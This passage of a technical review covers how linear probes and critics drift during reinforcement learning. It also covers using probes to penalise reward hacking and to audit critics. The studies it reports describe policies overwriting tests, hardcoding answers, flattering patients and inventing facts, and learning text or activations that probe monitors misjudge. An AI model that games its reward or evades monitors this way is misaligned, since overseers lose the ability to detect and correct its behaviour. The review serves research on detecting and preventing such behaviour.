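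Larger changes do not always damage a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

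A linear probe responds only to movement along its weight vector, so it may be unaffected by much of a rotation. In the models that imitated DeepSeek-R1, a simple geometric model based on the measured angles predicted that the old probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes, but they kept 88% to 98%.

Differences in the task probably explain some of the disagreement with Duan's results. Tsatsos's probes and Duan's most stable ones were both trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. Duan's XSTest probes lost 0.05 or more in only 7.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the personal information probes.

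Where a probe reads the model's activations may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well probes could decode who wrote a text, in several models before and after post-training. Probes fitted before post-training to activations on the text itself worked nearly as well afterwards. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted to the post-trained model decoded authorship less well than before post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. Refitting a probe may therefore not be enough, because it cannot recover information that is no longer present at the position it reads.

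None of these experiments isolates the effect of RLVR, which may move activations much less than other training does. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the available reinforcement-trained versions of the same base models had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's on each prompt. For the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96.

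But that check covered only prompts, and longer or more aggressive training could move the activations further. Xu and colleagues found that two RLVR-trained models shared only about 38% of their value neurons, which may be a sign of larger changes but might also be due to differences between the fitted probes.

### New kinds of response

Tsatsos's results also show that probes can perform much worse on unfamiliar text even when the model stays the same. The AUCs of the four base-model probes fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84 on new prompts from another benchmark. This drop was much larger than any caused by changing the model, though some of it may come from the new benchmark's different labels and harder distinctions.

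Thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the original unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the new ones. A detector may therefore need a new threshold even when its ranking is still useful.

During RLVR, the policy produces text that is unfamiliar to the critic. This makes reward hacking particularly hard to detect, because researchers often have to stage examples before the real behaviour appears. Wong and colleagues fitted probes to staged examples and tested them on hacks from runs without a penalty. They also fitted new probes to those hacks.

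The experiments covered the coding environment and two others. In medical chat, the flawed reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In biography writing, it gave extra weight to detail, and the policy learned to invent facts. For coding, the staged examples included deceptive answers; for medical chat, responses from a model told to be sycophantic; and for biographies, labelled hallucinations.

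| Environment | AUC, probe fitted to staged or unrelated examples | AUC, probe fitted to hacks from training |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.84 | 0.983 |
| Medical chat | 0.65 | 0.911 |
| Biographies | 0.68 | 0.918 |

The gap shows how much a probe can gain from examples of the actual behaviour, but not how much of the loss comes from drift. The staged examples were a poor match from the start because they involved lying in conversation rather than overwriting tests. The test sets also differed in size, and the probes in the right-hand column were trained on other hacks from the same three training runs. Those probes may also have learned to recognise responses from a trained model, because the honest examples included responses written before training.

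The coding probe's threshold was also unreliable. A setting meant to flag 10% of honest responses flagged 39.7% of them in the coding environment, while catching 88% of the hacks. A stricter setting, meant to flag 5% of honest responses, flagged 9.6% and caught only 51% of the hacks.

Staged examples work better when they closely resemble the real behaviour. Jiang and colleagues' monitors, for instance, generalised well to attempts made without the permissive prompts, but less well to kinds of cheating that were not in their training data.

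It is hard to know in advance which behaviour to stage. In one coding environment in *SimHack* (2026), ordinary incorrect programs were common among responses that passed only the example tests, and programs with hardcoded answers were much rarer. But the hardcoded programs came to dominate training. A probe fitted to the most common failures at the start would have had few examples of hardcoding.

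Elaborate staged deception may be just as misleading. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that hacks that emerge in training are often lazy and obvious, and hidden ones almost never appear. That finding concerns hacks detectable from the output alone, so hidden ones may be more common in other settings.

### What refitting can repair

Refitting can correct all three kinds of drift if the information is still in the activations, but each requires different data.

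| What has changed | Data that a refit needs |
|---|---|
| The pass rate | Fresh verifier scores from the current policy |
| The activations | Labelled text run through the current model |
| The kinds of response | New responses with correct labels |

If only the activations have drifted, old responses and labels are enough to retrain the critic, as long as the labels are still correct. A program that overwrites the tests is still a hack, so its label can be reused, but an old pass rate needs to be measured again because the policy may now do better on that prompt. If the policy has learned new kinds of hack, the critic also needs labels for them from a source other than the verifier.

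When the goal is to predict the verifier's score, POISE handles all three changes together, because every refit uses new responses, the current policy's activations and fresh scores. Each step adds 512 examples, so a single buffer of 4,096 covers only eight steps. The main experiments used separate probes for mathematics, code and the remaining tasks, so each probe's examples may have gone back further.

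Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the predictions with the average score of eight fresh rollouts on each validation prompt. In the Qwen3-4B run, mean absolute error and correlation stayed stable while the policy improved. This is direct evidence that online refitting can keep a critic useful during RLVR. It does not show how much drift the refitting prevented, which would require running a frozen probe alongside the refitted one.

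The measurement could also miss a modest loss of accuracy. On a prompt with a 30% pass rate, the average of eight rollouts differs from the true rate by 0.133 on average, so even a perfect critic would have a measured error of 0.133. A critic that always predicted 0.4 would have a measured error of 0.156. Averaging over prompts makes such a difference easier to detect, but it can hide a problem in one kind of task.

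The short run is a more important limitation. Two passes through the data would take about 720 steps, but the two-day compute limit may have ended the Qwen3-4B run sooner. A policy that keeps changing could eventually produce responses that a linear probe cannot judge well, even with recent examples.

A short buffer can also discard rare cases. If one response in a thousand is a hack, a buffer of 4,096 responses contains only about four hacks. Having so few hardly affects a baseline, but a detector refitted only to recent responses could lose the ability to detect hacks. Keeping older labelled hacks and running them through the current model would prevent that.

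### How drift affects each job

Drift does the least harm when the critic is used as a baseline. If the pass rate has risen to 0.7 and the probe still predicts 0.3, the average squared multiplier is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for an accurate baseline and 0.70 for none. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response, its error only adds noise.

The same error can do more damage when the critic's score replaces the final reward. If half of a group's continuations have finished with an average score of 0.7, and the critic gives 0.3 to the unfinished half, which are equally promising, the finished ones get an average advantage of +0.2 and the unfinished ones get −0.2, so training favours finishing early.

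When the critic supplies the whole reward, the effect of drift depends on what the critic measures and which model it reads. The probes in Prasad and colleagues' method judge whether a correction fixes a false claim, which doesn't depend on the policy's current ability. They also read a frozen model, so drift can come only from new kinds of text. If the probes overrate some of that text, training will teach the policy to produce more of it, and drift will lead to exploitation.

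Even a fairly small loss of accuracy in a cheating detector can change what training favours. Suppose a response earns 1 point if it passes and the detector doesn't flag it. Hacks always pass, while honest attempts pass 35% of the time and are never flagged, so they average 0.35 points. If the detector catches 80% of hacks, a hack averages 0.2 points and training favours honest work. If drift lowers the detection rate to 50%, a hack averages 0.5 points and training favours cheating. The detector may still rate most hacks as more suspicious than most honest responses, so changing its threshold could be enough to make training favour honest work again.

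## Using a probe to penalise cheating during training

Using a detector's output in the reward adds another threat to its accuracy besides drift. Training then favours any change that lowers the detector's score, so the policy can learn to cheat less or to produce responses or activations that the detector misjudges. Researchers have observed both outcomes, and the differences between their experiments give some idea of when a penalty works.

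### How a penalty puts pressure on the probe

Let g be the probe, h_θ(x, y) the policy's activations on a response, t the threshold and w the size of the penalty. The penalised reward is

R(x, y) − w · 1[g(h_θ(x, y)) > t]

The last factor is 1 if the probe's score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on whether the response is honest, so a hack that scores below the threshold keeps its full reward, and an honest response that scores above it loses w.

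The damage depends on which hacks the probe misses. In the earlier example, a detector that caught 80% of hacks made honest work score higher than hacking. That holds for every kind of hack only if the detector misses hacks at random. A detector could also reach 80% by catching every hack of one kind and missing every hack of another kind that makes up 20% of the total. The missed kind would then receive a full point every time. If each round of training doubles its frequency relative to the other kind, the detection rate falls from 80% to 67%, then 50%, then 33%, even though the detector has not changed.

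### When hacking still pays

Wong and colleagues tested penalties in their coding, medical chat and biography environments. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, without a chain of thought, using 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Most of the experiments used the coding environment, where code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the policy collapsed into responses that rarely solved anything.

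Without a monitor, the policy hacked in all ten coding runs. The researchers then subtracted 3 points from the reward for any response that a monitor flagged, using a probe as the monitor in some runs and a language-model judge in others. The policy still hacked in most of these runs. With the loophole closed, the policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

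Some of this failure may be simple arithmetic. For a monitor that is right 90% of the time, Wong and colleagues compare the expected reward for hacking with the reward for attempting the problem, which succeeds about 35% of the time when hacking takes off:

Hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

Trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

More generally, let d be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, and s the honest pass rate. Honest work then earns more if

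w(d − f) > 3(1 − s)

With a penalty of 3, the difference between the two flagging rates has to exceed the honest failure rate, which is 0.65 here.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Language-model judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

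Only the 90% monitor exceeds 0.65. By this estimate, hacking would have earned at least as much reward as honest work under the real monitors, even if their errors had been random. The estimate is rough because the researchers measured the real monitors on hacks from finished runs, and hacks that appear early in training may be easier or harder to detect.

The difference between the two flagging rates in the table is a fairer basis for comparison than accuracy. It is almost the same for the probe and the 70% simulated monitor, so hacking should be about equally rewarding under either. The simulated monitor still did at least as well as the probe, which is better evidence that systematic errors do harm than the comparison of accuracies was.

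A judge's accuracy before training also didn't reliably predict how well it would work. Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 correctly judged 85.7% and 85.2% of the test responses, but after training, the policies monitored by Qwen3-235B solved 12.7% of problems honestly, compared with 19.4% for those monitored by GLM 5.1. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although the researchers tested only four judges.

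### What the penalty did to the probe

Wong and colleagues used the probe to score the same responses with activations from both the trained policy and the starting model, to separate changes in text from changes in activations. They call the difference between the two scores representation drift. In runs with a probe penalty, the policy first settled on hacks that the probe already misjudged in the starting model. After hacking had become common, the activations shifted too, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

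The drift was largest at layer 22, where the probe read the activations, and smaller at layer 18. Probes at layer 9 showed none, and those at layers 27 and 35 showed a slight rise. Ordinary training would probably not cause the most drift at the layer with the probe, so this suggests that the penalty caused much of it.

The probe fitted to hacks from three unmonitored runs did better. The researchers repeated those runs with this probe as the penalty, using the same seeds, which mainly fix the order of the training data. The model did not hack in any of the three runs, and the probe's score did not measurably drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds, but its score drifted by −0.32 in those runs. A probe that stays reliable during training may therefore need examples from almost the same run, which would be too expensive for most large-scale training.

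The penalty can suppress hacking while making the probe worse at detecting it. In one run, the researchers set the threshold so low that the probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start. The policy never learned to hack, so essentially all the flags were false alarms, and the penalty steadily reduced them. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, and its detection rate on a stored set of real hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%.

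### Discarding flagged responses

Training can exclude a flagged response from both the group average and the update, rather than penalising it. Wong and colleagues call this screening.

Suppose four honest attempts all fail the tests, so each earns 0.5, and the probe wrongly flags one of them. With a penalty of 3, the flagged attempt scores −2.5 and the group averages −0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −2.25 for the flagged attempt and +0.75 for the others. This update favours only a lower probe score and teaches the policy nothing about programming. If the procedure instead discards the flagged attempt, the other three have equal scores, so their advantages are zero and the probe has no effect.

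Screening eliminated the measured drift in the probe runs. The model still hacked in some of these runs, because a hack the probe doesn't flag keeps its full reward under either method. Screening gave no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every true hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They counted a response as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and did not also solve the problem. Responses that solved the problem and overwrote the tests stayed in training with full reward, which reinforced overwriting them. Screening also gave the discarded hacks no negative advantage, so training did not directly discourage them.

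### Stronger signals and easier problems

A penalty can be too weak to affect training, or so strong that the policy learns mainly from it. Wong and colleagues measured its strength as the average penalty in the first 20 steps relative to the rest of the reward. They varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for passing, changed the threshold, and compared a fixed penalty with one proportional to the monitor's score.

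Stronger signals went with less hacking (r = −0.65) but also, weakly, with more negative drift in the probe's scores (r = −0.24, or about 6% of the variation). The harm was clearer with a proportional penalty at double weight, where 40% of runs collapsed into responses that made no serious attempt at the problem. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking.

Using easier problems reduced hacking without putting more pressure on the monitor. The starting pass rate was 20% on the standard coding problems and 49% on an easier set of the same size. With the easier set, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, and the final policies solved about 4 percentage points more test problems. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps left the share that hacked almost unchanged, so the easier problems did not just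 delay hacking.

The inequality above suggests why easier problems also help when there is a monitor. If honest attempts pass 49% of the time, the monitor's flagging rates need to differ by only 0.51, and the judge in the table would meet that requirement. Without a monitor, easier problems probably help because honest successes raise the group average, which gives the first hacks a smaller advantage.

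The researchers then combined these changes in the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced hard prompts with easier ones, and either screened responses with a probe or applied a penalty using a more capable judge. In medical chat, the original probe penalty had no effect, but the improved version cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. In advance tests, the new threshold caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of other responses, so the improved version discarded many honest answers.

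In biography writing, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in earlier tests but caught only about 30% as hacking became more common, and better training design could not make up for the hacks it missed.

### Training directly through the probe

Wong and colleagues used the probe's output only as part of a reward. Another option is to calculate how each activation affects the probe's score and change the model's weights to lower that score directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this to make models less harmful or more honest. It uses no task reward, and only the probe provides information about the desired behaviour.

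The model first writes responses to a batch of prompts. A linear probe then gives each token a score z(h) = w·h + b, where w is now the probe's weights and a positive score indicates harmful or dishonest text. Training minimises

L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β L_KL

The first term is zero once a token's score is −1 or lower, so it doesn't penalise tokens that are safely on the desired side. The second term, weighted by β, penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary instructions. Some versions add the losses from several probes.

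The researchers mainly compared a frozen probe with one they refitted after every model update. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their scores for useful help with harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitted probes reduced harmfulness much further and left general ability almost unchanged.

Refitting the probe matters because training can otherwise reduce the loss by lowering every score equally. Suppose harmful text scores +1 and harmless text scores −1, giving losses of 2 and 0. If training lowers both scores by 2, to −1 and −3, both losses become zero, although the two kinds of text are as far apart as before. Roughly this happened with the frozen probes, whose scores on harmful and harmless responses fell together. Refitting moves the boundary back between the two groups, so a uniform shift reduces the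 loss only briefly.

The refitted probes also improved honesty in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. Its honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe at each layer and to 0.75 with several. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 questions they used for these scores, which inflates the scores somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the larger gain.

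In the harmfulness experiments, the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, gave empty answers or produced disrupted text, especially in the Mistral model. A probe can penalise harmful activations without defining a good response. The honesty-trained model did not have this problem, and its answers remained coherent.

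### Can a fresh probe still find the behaviour?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models' activations and tested them on held-out examples. If training had hidden the property from linear probes in general, these probes should have done badly.

| Model and property | Before training | After training against one probe per layer | After training against several non-linear probes |
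|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These AUCs are good evidence that the information was still available. They do not show that the models behaved well, since fresh probes did equally well on models that had stayed harmful after training against frozen probes. The test also depended on reliable labels for harmful and dishonest text, and the training was short, with 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

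In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran a similar test on Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no alignment training. They sampled five responses to each toxic comment and used a probe to choose the least and most toxic. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a classifier that read only the text instead of the probe.

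| Source of the preferences | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The starting model gave toxic responses 23% of the time, so training on the probes' preferences reduced toxicity. It also left toxicity easier to detect than training on the text classifier's preferences did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish the preferred responses makes the model more likely to keep the features that the probe reads.

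Another, simpler reason may be that the probe scored responses from the original model before DPO began, so later changes in the model's activations could not affect the labels. The experiment therefore put much less pressure on the probe than a penalty recalculated at every step would. It also used only one seed and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so small differences between methods mean little.

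Wehner and Fritz also trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising a frozen probe's score directly. The penalty reduced the toxicity rate only from 38% to 35%, which is within the noise of the test. Newly trained probes reached AUCs of 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as without the penalty, so the penalty had again not removed the information about toxicity.

### Where a penalty produced honest policies

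In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on a task that rewards cheating. The models wrote short Python functions and earned a reward for passing a test shown in the prompt. A function could pass by returning the expected answer without calculating it. Hidden tests checked whether the function worked.

The researchers trained a linear probe on examples of true and false statements in conversation. After each statement they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and the probe read the activations on "Yes". When training the policy, they subtracted a penalty based on the probe's score from the reward. They also applied the usual KL penalty, with an adjustable weight, for moving away from the original model.

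They distinguish four outcomes of training against the probe. The policy may solve the task honestly, or it may cheat in a way that the probe still detects. It may also cheat in text that the probe misjudges even when applied to the original model. Or its activations may change so that the probe misses cheating it would have detected in the original model.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that the changes in activations appeared with or without the probe penalty, so ordinary drift was enough to cause them. The penalty instead encouraged text that the probe misjudged. Taufeeque and colleagues obtained honest policies more often as they raised both the KL weight and the probe penalty, and did so reliably with a KL weight of 0.1. With strong enough settings, these policies performed about as well as models trained without an incentive to cheat.

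### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one of them for success.

| Experiment | How the probe affected training | Did the task reward bad behaviour? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | Reward only | Yes | Most runs hacked, and probe scores drifted |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Reward only | Yes | Honest with a strong KL term and penalty |
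| *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, frozen | Directly through the probe | No | Harmful answers persisted |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, refitted | Directly through the probe | No | Less harmful and more honest |
| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | Labels made before training | No | Less toxic |
| Wehner and Fritz, imitation | Directly through the probe | Yes | Little change |

One important difference is how the probe's score affects the model's weights. A penalty in reinforcement learning acts only on which responses the policy writes. Training directly through the probe acts on the activations for a given response, much as using self-certainty directly as a loss acted on the predictions for a given text. Direct training can therefore lower a frozen probe's score much more easily without changing the model's behaviour.

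Taufeeque and colleagues use a theoretical argument about policy gradients to explain why their penalty encouraged only misleading text. But Wong and colleagues found drift concentrated around the probed layer, and no drift when they used screening. These findings may be compatible, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so making low-scoring text more likely could shift the activations as a side effect.

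The KL term may explain some of the disagreement. It keeps the policy close to the original model, which leaves less room for unusual responses or activations, so the probe is used in conditions closer to those it was fitted on. Wong and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001, while Taufeeque and colleagues reliably got honest policies with a weight of 0.1, though the weights are not directly comparable because the two rewards have different scales.

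Refitting probably matters most when training acts directly on the activations. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, every refit used the same labelled texts, run through the current model. As with ordinary drift, refitting this way corrects for changes in the activations, but detecting a new kind of hack would still require new labels.

The source of the original labels matters for the same reason. Wong and colleagues trained their first coding probe on conversational examples, which were a poor match for overwritten tests. Taufeeque and colleagues also used conversational examples, but their probe had a high AUC on the coding task before training. Testing a refitted probe in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, with several KL weights, would help separate these explanations.

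### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

These results bear on a wider dispute about whether developers should train models on interpretability signals. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls this "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers need interpretability tools to detect misbehaviour, and that using the same tools in training teaches the model to defeat them. Developers then lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they most need it.

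This argument does not require the probe to fail immediately. A penalty can improve behaviour while weakening the probe, as in Wong and colleagues' run where the detection rate fell to 48%. Fitting a new probe is a good remedy when developers have reliable labels. They may have none for subtle deception, and could then be unable to tell whether the model has become honest or the probe has become less sensitive.

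Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Wong's co-authors, argues that researchers should study the technique before deciding whether to rule it out. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Activations may also make some goals much easier to specify, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it is being observed. Even an imperfect probe may be enough if honest behaviour is easier for training to find than a way around the probe.

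That last argument fits several of the results. Cheating was less common with easier coding problems, which made honest work more rewarding, and with a stronger KL term, which probably made unusual ways around the probe harder to reach.

Nanda is more wary of refitting probes during training, because this could gradually produce a model that no new probe can read. The fresh-probe results are encouraging, but 50 updates are too few to rule this out. Some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers trained a new probe from scratch after every update instead of adjusting the old one.

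In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward use of these signals in language models but sees a possible exception. If the reward cannot directly change the activations that the detector reads, training cannot directly make those activations misleading. Prasad and colleagues come close to this arrangement by using a frozen reader. Byrnes notes that the policy can still happen to produce behaviour that the detector misses, and reinforcement learning will then make that behaviour more common.

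Keeping some detectors out of training would be a compromise between the two positions, but the held-out detectors may share the weaknesses of the one used for training. Wong and colleagues tested this with language-model judges. In three runs where the judge used for training lost 43% of its accuracy, three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%.

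## How to detect that a critic has stopped being reliable

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, even judges kept out of training lost much of their accuracy, so comparing one judge with another is a weak test of reliability. Developers have to check the critic against verifier scores, which are plentiful, and the verifier against evidence of intended success, which takes much more work to collect.

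### Explained variance

The cheapest check uses scores that training collects anyway. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variation in those scores that the critic accounts for:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R)

Here R is the verifier's score and V̂ is the critic's prediction. A critic that predicts every score exactly has an EV of 1, and one that always makes the same prediction has an EV of 0. A negative EV means that subtracting the predictions makes the scores more variable.

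To see what determines EV, write the score as the true value plus chance, R = V + ε, and the prediction as the true value plus an error, V̂ = V + e. If the critic's error is unrelated to chance, then

Var(R) = Var(V) + Var(ε)

Var(R − V̂) = Var(e) + Var(ε)

EV = (Var(V) − Var(e)) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

Explained variance (EV) is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) proves this and uses it to choose a baseline. Its method, Explained Variance Policy Optimization, subtracts the critic's prediction when EV is positive, as PPO does, and the group's average score otherwise, as GRPO does.

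The tests used small Qwen2.5 models on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), a slippery grid (FrozenLake), online shopping tasks (WebShop) and competition mathematics. The table gives each method's best success rate on the validation tasks.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

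Each validation set had only 32 tasks, so the four-point lead in mathematics is weak evidence. The Sokoban result is much larger, and other experiments support the explanation. For roughly the first 150 steps of PPO on Sokoban, EV was low, the updates were unusually large, and the policy learned little. Replacing the critic with the average score for the first 50 steps sped up learning, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. Of five switching thresholds between −0.2 and 0.2, zero worked best.

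EV can also fall again later in training. On FrozenLake, the method began rejecting the critic more often around step 80, when the policy stopped improving.

The result depends on which rollouts go into the calculation. Pan and colleagues' algorithm computes EV separately for each prompt's group. At the start of a response, the critic makes the same prediction for the whole group, so EV is zero and the test is informative only later on. Pooling several prompts avoids this but makes the test easier to pass, because the critic is then compared with a single average for all the prompts, whereas GRPO uses a separate average for each.

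The theorem also concerns the true variances, and Pan and colleagues do not bound the error from estimating them with a small batch. A single negative reading is therefore a poor reason to discard a critic, although switching to the group average for one step does little harm.

### What explained variance misses

Adding a constant to every prediction leaves EV unchanged. The four prompts from the background section have pass rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The variance of the true values is 0.05 and the average variance due to chance is 0.19, so a perfect critic has an EV of 0.05/0.24, or 0.21, and so does a critic that is 0.3 too high on every prompt.

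That critic is a worse baseline than a constant. Its average squared multiplier is 0.19 + 0.3² = 0.28, compared with 0.24 for a baseline of 0.4 on every prompt. Replacing Var(R − V̂) in the formula with the mean squared error, E[(R − V̂)²], correctly gives a negative value, −0.17. Some training procedures subtract each batch's average advantage, which removes a constant error, but the error would still matter for a critic that replaces some of the final scores.

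The example also shows that a low EV can be the best possible one. A critic with no information about the response being scored can reach an EV of at most Var(V)/Var(R). This limit equals the correlation between the scores of two independent rollouts on the same prompt, so it is easy to estimate. An EV well above it suggests that the critic is using information about the response itself, which would make it unsafe as a baseline for that response.

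The highest explained variance (EV) a critic can reach changes as the policy changes. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.3 and half 0.7, a perfect critic's EV is 0.16. If training moves these rates to 0.05 and 0.95, it is 0.81. EV can therefore rise substantially because the policy has become more predictable, even if the critic's errors have not shrunk.

This complicates one of the more detailed records of a critic during training. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained models to decide when to use tools such as a search engine. Their critic, a small network on top of the policy, predicts whether the final answer will be correct. They measured its EV on held-out rollouts every 50 steps, and the table shows some of the results.

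| Training step | 7-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The steady rise is good evidence that a critic trained alongside the policy can keep up with it, although some of the rise may come from a higher ceiling. Both models overtook a PPO baseline at about the step where EV reached 0.60. Two runs are too few to establish 0.60 as a general threshold, especially since the ceiling differs between tasks.

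Kumar and colleagues' critic started with an EV of 0.52 because they had trained it before the policy, on a curated mix of questions that the model could and could not answer without tools. In the larger model, this training gave a calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.137 after the same amount of training on random data and 0.238 with no preparation.

Their method gives credit for each change in the critic's prediction, but EV does not directly test those changes. They therefore examined 261 cases in which a search had found the answer. The prediction rose 79% of the time when the model copied the answer into its notes and fell 72% of the time when the model left it out. Critics that give credit to individual steps need this kind of check, because a critic can rank questions well and still misjudge what happens within a response.

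Explained variance (EV) computed from the verifier's scores cannot show whether the policy is exploiting the verifier. Suppose the policy reward hacks on half the prompts and always passes those, while its honest attempts on the other half pass 35% of the time. A critic that predicts 1 for the hacked prompts and 0.35 for the rest has an EV of 0.48 against the verifier's scores. Its EV is −1.52 against success at the intended task, which is 0 on the hacked prompts.

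### Designing an audit

The rollouts sampled for an audit can also help refit the critic, as long as the comparison with its predictions comes first.

The prompts used to check the critic should be chosen at random. Checking only the cases where the critic seems unsure catches errors efficiently, but it misses errors in the cases where the critic seems sure. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic votes several times on whether a machine-learning idea will work, and the system tests the idea when the votes disagree enough. On benchmark data, this caught about 70% of the critic's errors while testing about 30% of the ideas.

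But those tests give a misleading estimate of the critic's overall accuracy, because by these figures errors are more than five times as common among the tested ideas as among the rest. A policy that learns to exploit the critic is also likely to produce responses that the critic confidently overrates, and this system would rarely test them. The remedy is to test a random share of the confident cases too, much as AC2 audits some of its ready problems.

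Audits should report the signed error, V̂ − R, as well as the absolute error. The average signed error shows whether the critic is too high or too low, and chance cancels out as the sample grows. With one rollout on each of n random prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of V̂ − R. For scores of 0 and 1, s is at most 0.5 if EV is not negative. A margin of 0.05 therefore takes 385 independent rollouts, and a margin of 0.025 takes 1,537.

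Running many rollouts on a few prompts gives a less precise estimate of the critic's error than running one rollout on each of many prompts. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, and the variance due to chance is 0.19 per rollout. Then 385 prompts with one rollout each give a 95% margin of error of 0.046, while 24 prompts with sixteen rollouts each give 0.074.

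The average error can also be near zero because errors in different domains cancel. If a critic scores code 0.2 too high and mathematics 0.2 too low, and the two are equally common, its average error is zero. Detecting this requires a separate estimate for each domain, and a margin of 0.05 in each of four domains takes 1,540 rollouts in total.

Breaking results down by difficulty can make an accurate critic look wrong. Suppose a perfect critic predicts 0.5 for prompts that the policy passes half the time. By chance, only two of eight rollouts pass on some of these prompts. If the audit uses those same rollouts to label the prompts "hard", the critic will appear to be 0.25 too high on them. Grouping prompts by the critic's prediction, or by difficulty measured on separate rollouts, avoids this.

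### The noise floor

Absolute error is harder to interpret because even a perfect critic has some measured error due to chance, as in POISE's validation checks. The table shows the average size of that error.

| Rollouts per prompt | True pass rate 0.5 | True pass rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 0.137 | 0.066 |
| 16 | 0.098 | 0.044 |

Even if a critic correctly predicts a pass rate of 0.5, sampling noise over eight rollouts produces a mean absolute error of 0.137, so a measured error of that size is no evidence of a fault. This noise is smaller when the pass rate is near 0 or 1, so the measured error can halve as the policy improves even though the critic is no more accurate.

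Squared error avoids the floor with only two rollouts per prompt. If their scores are R₁ and R₂, then

E[(R₁ − V̂)(R₂ − V̂)] = (V − V̂)²

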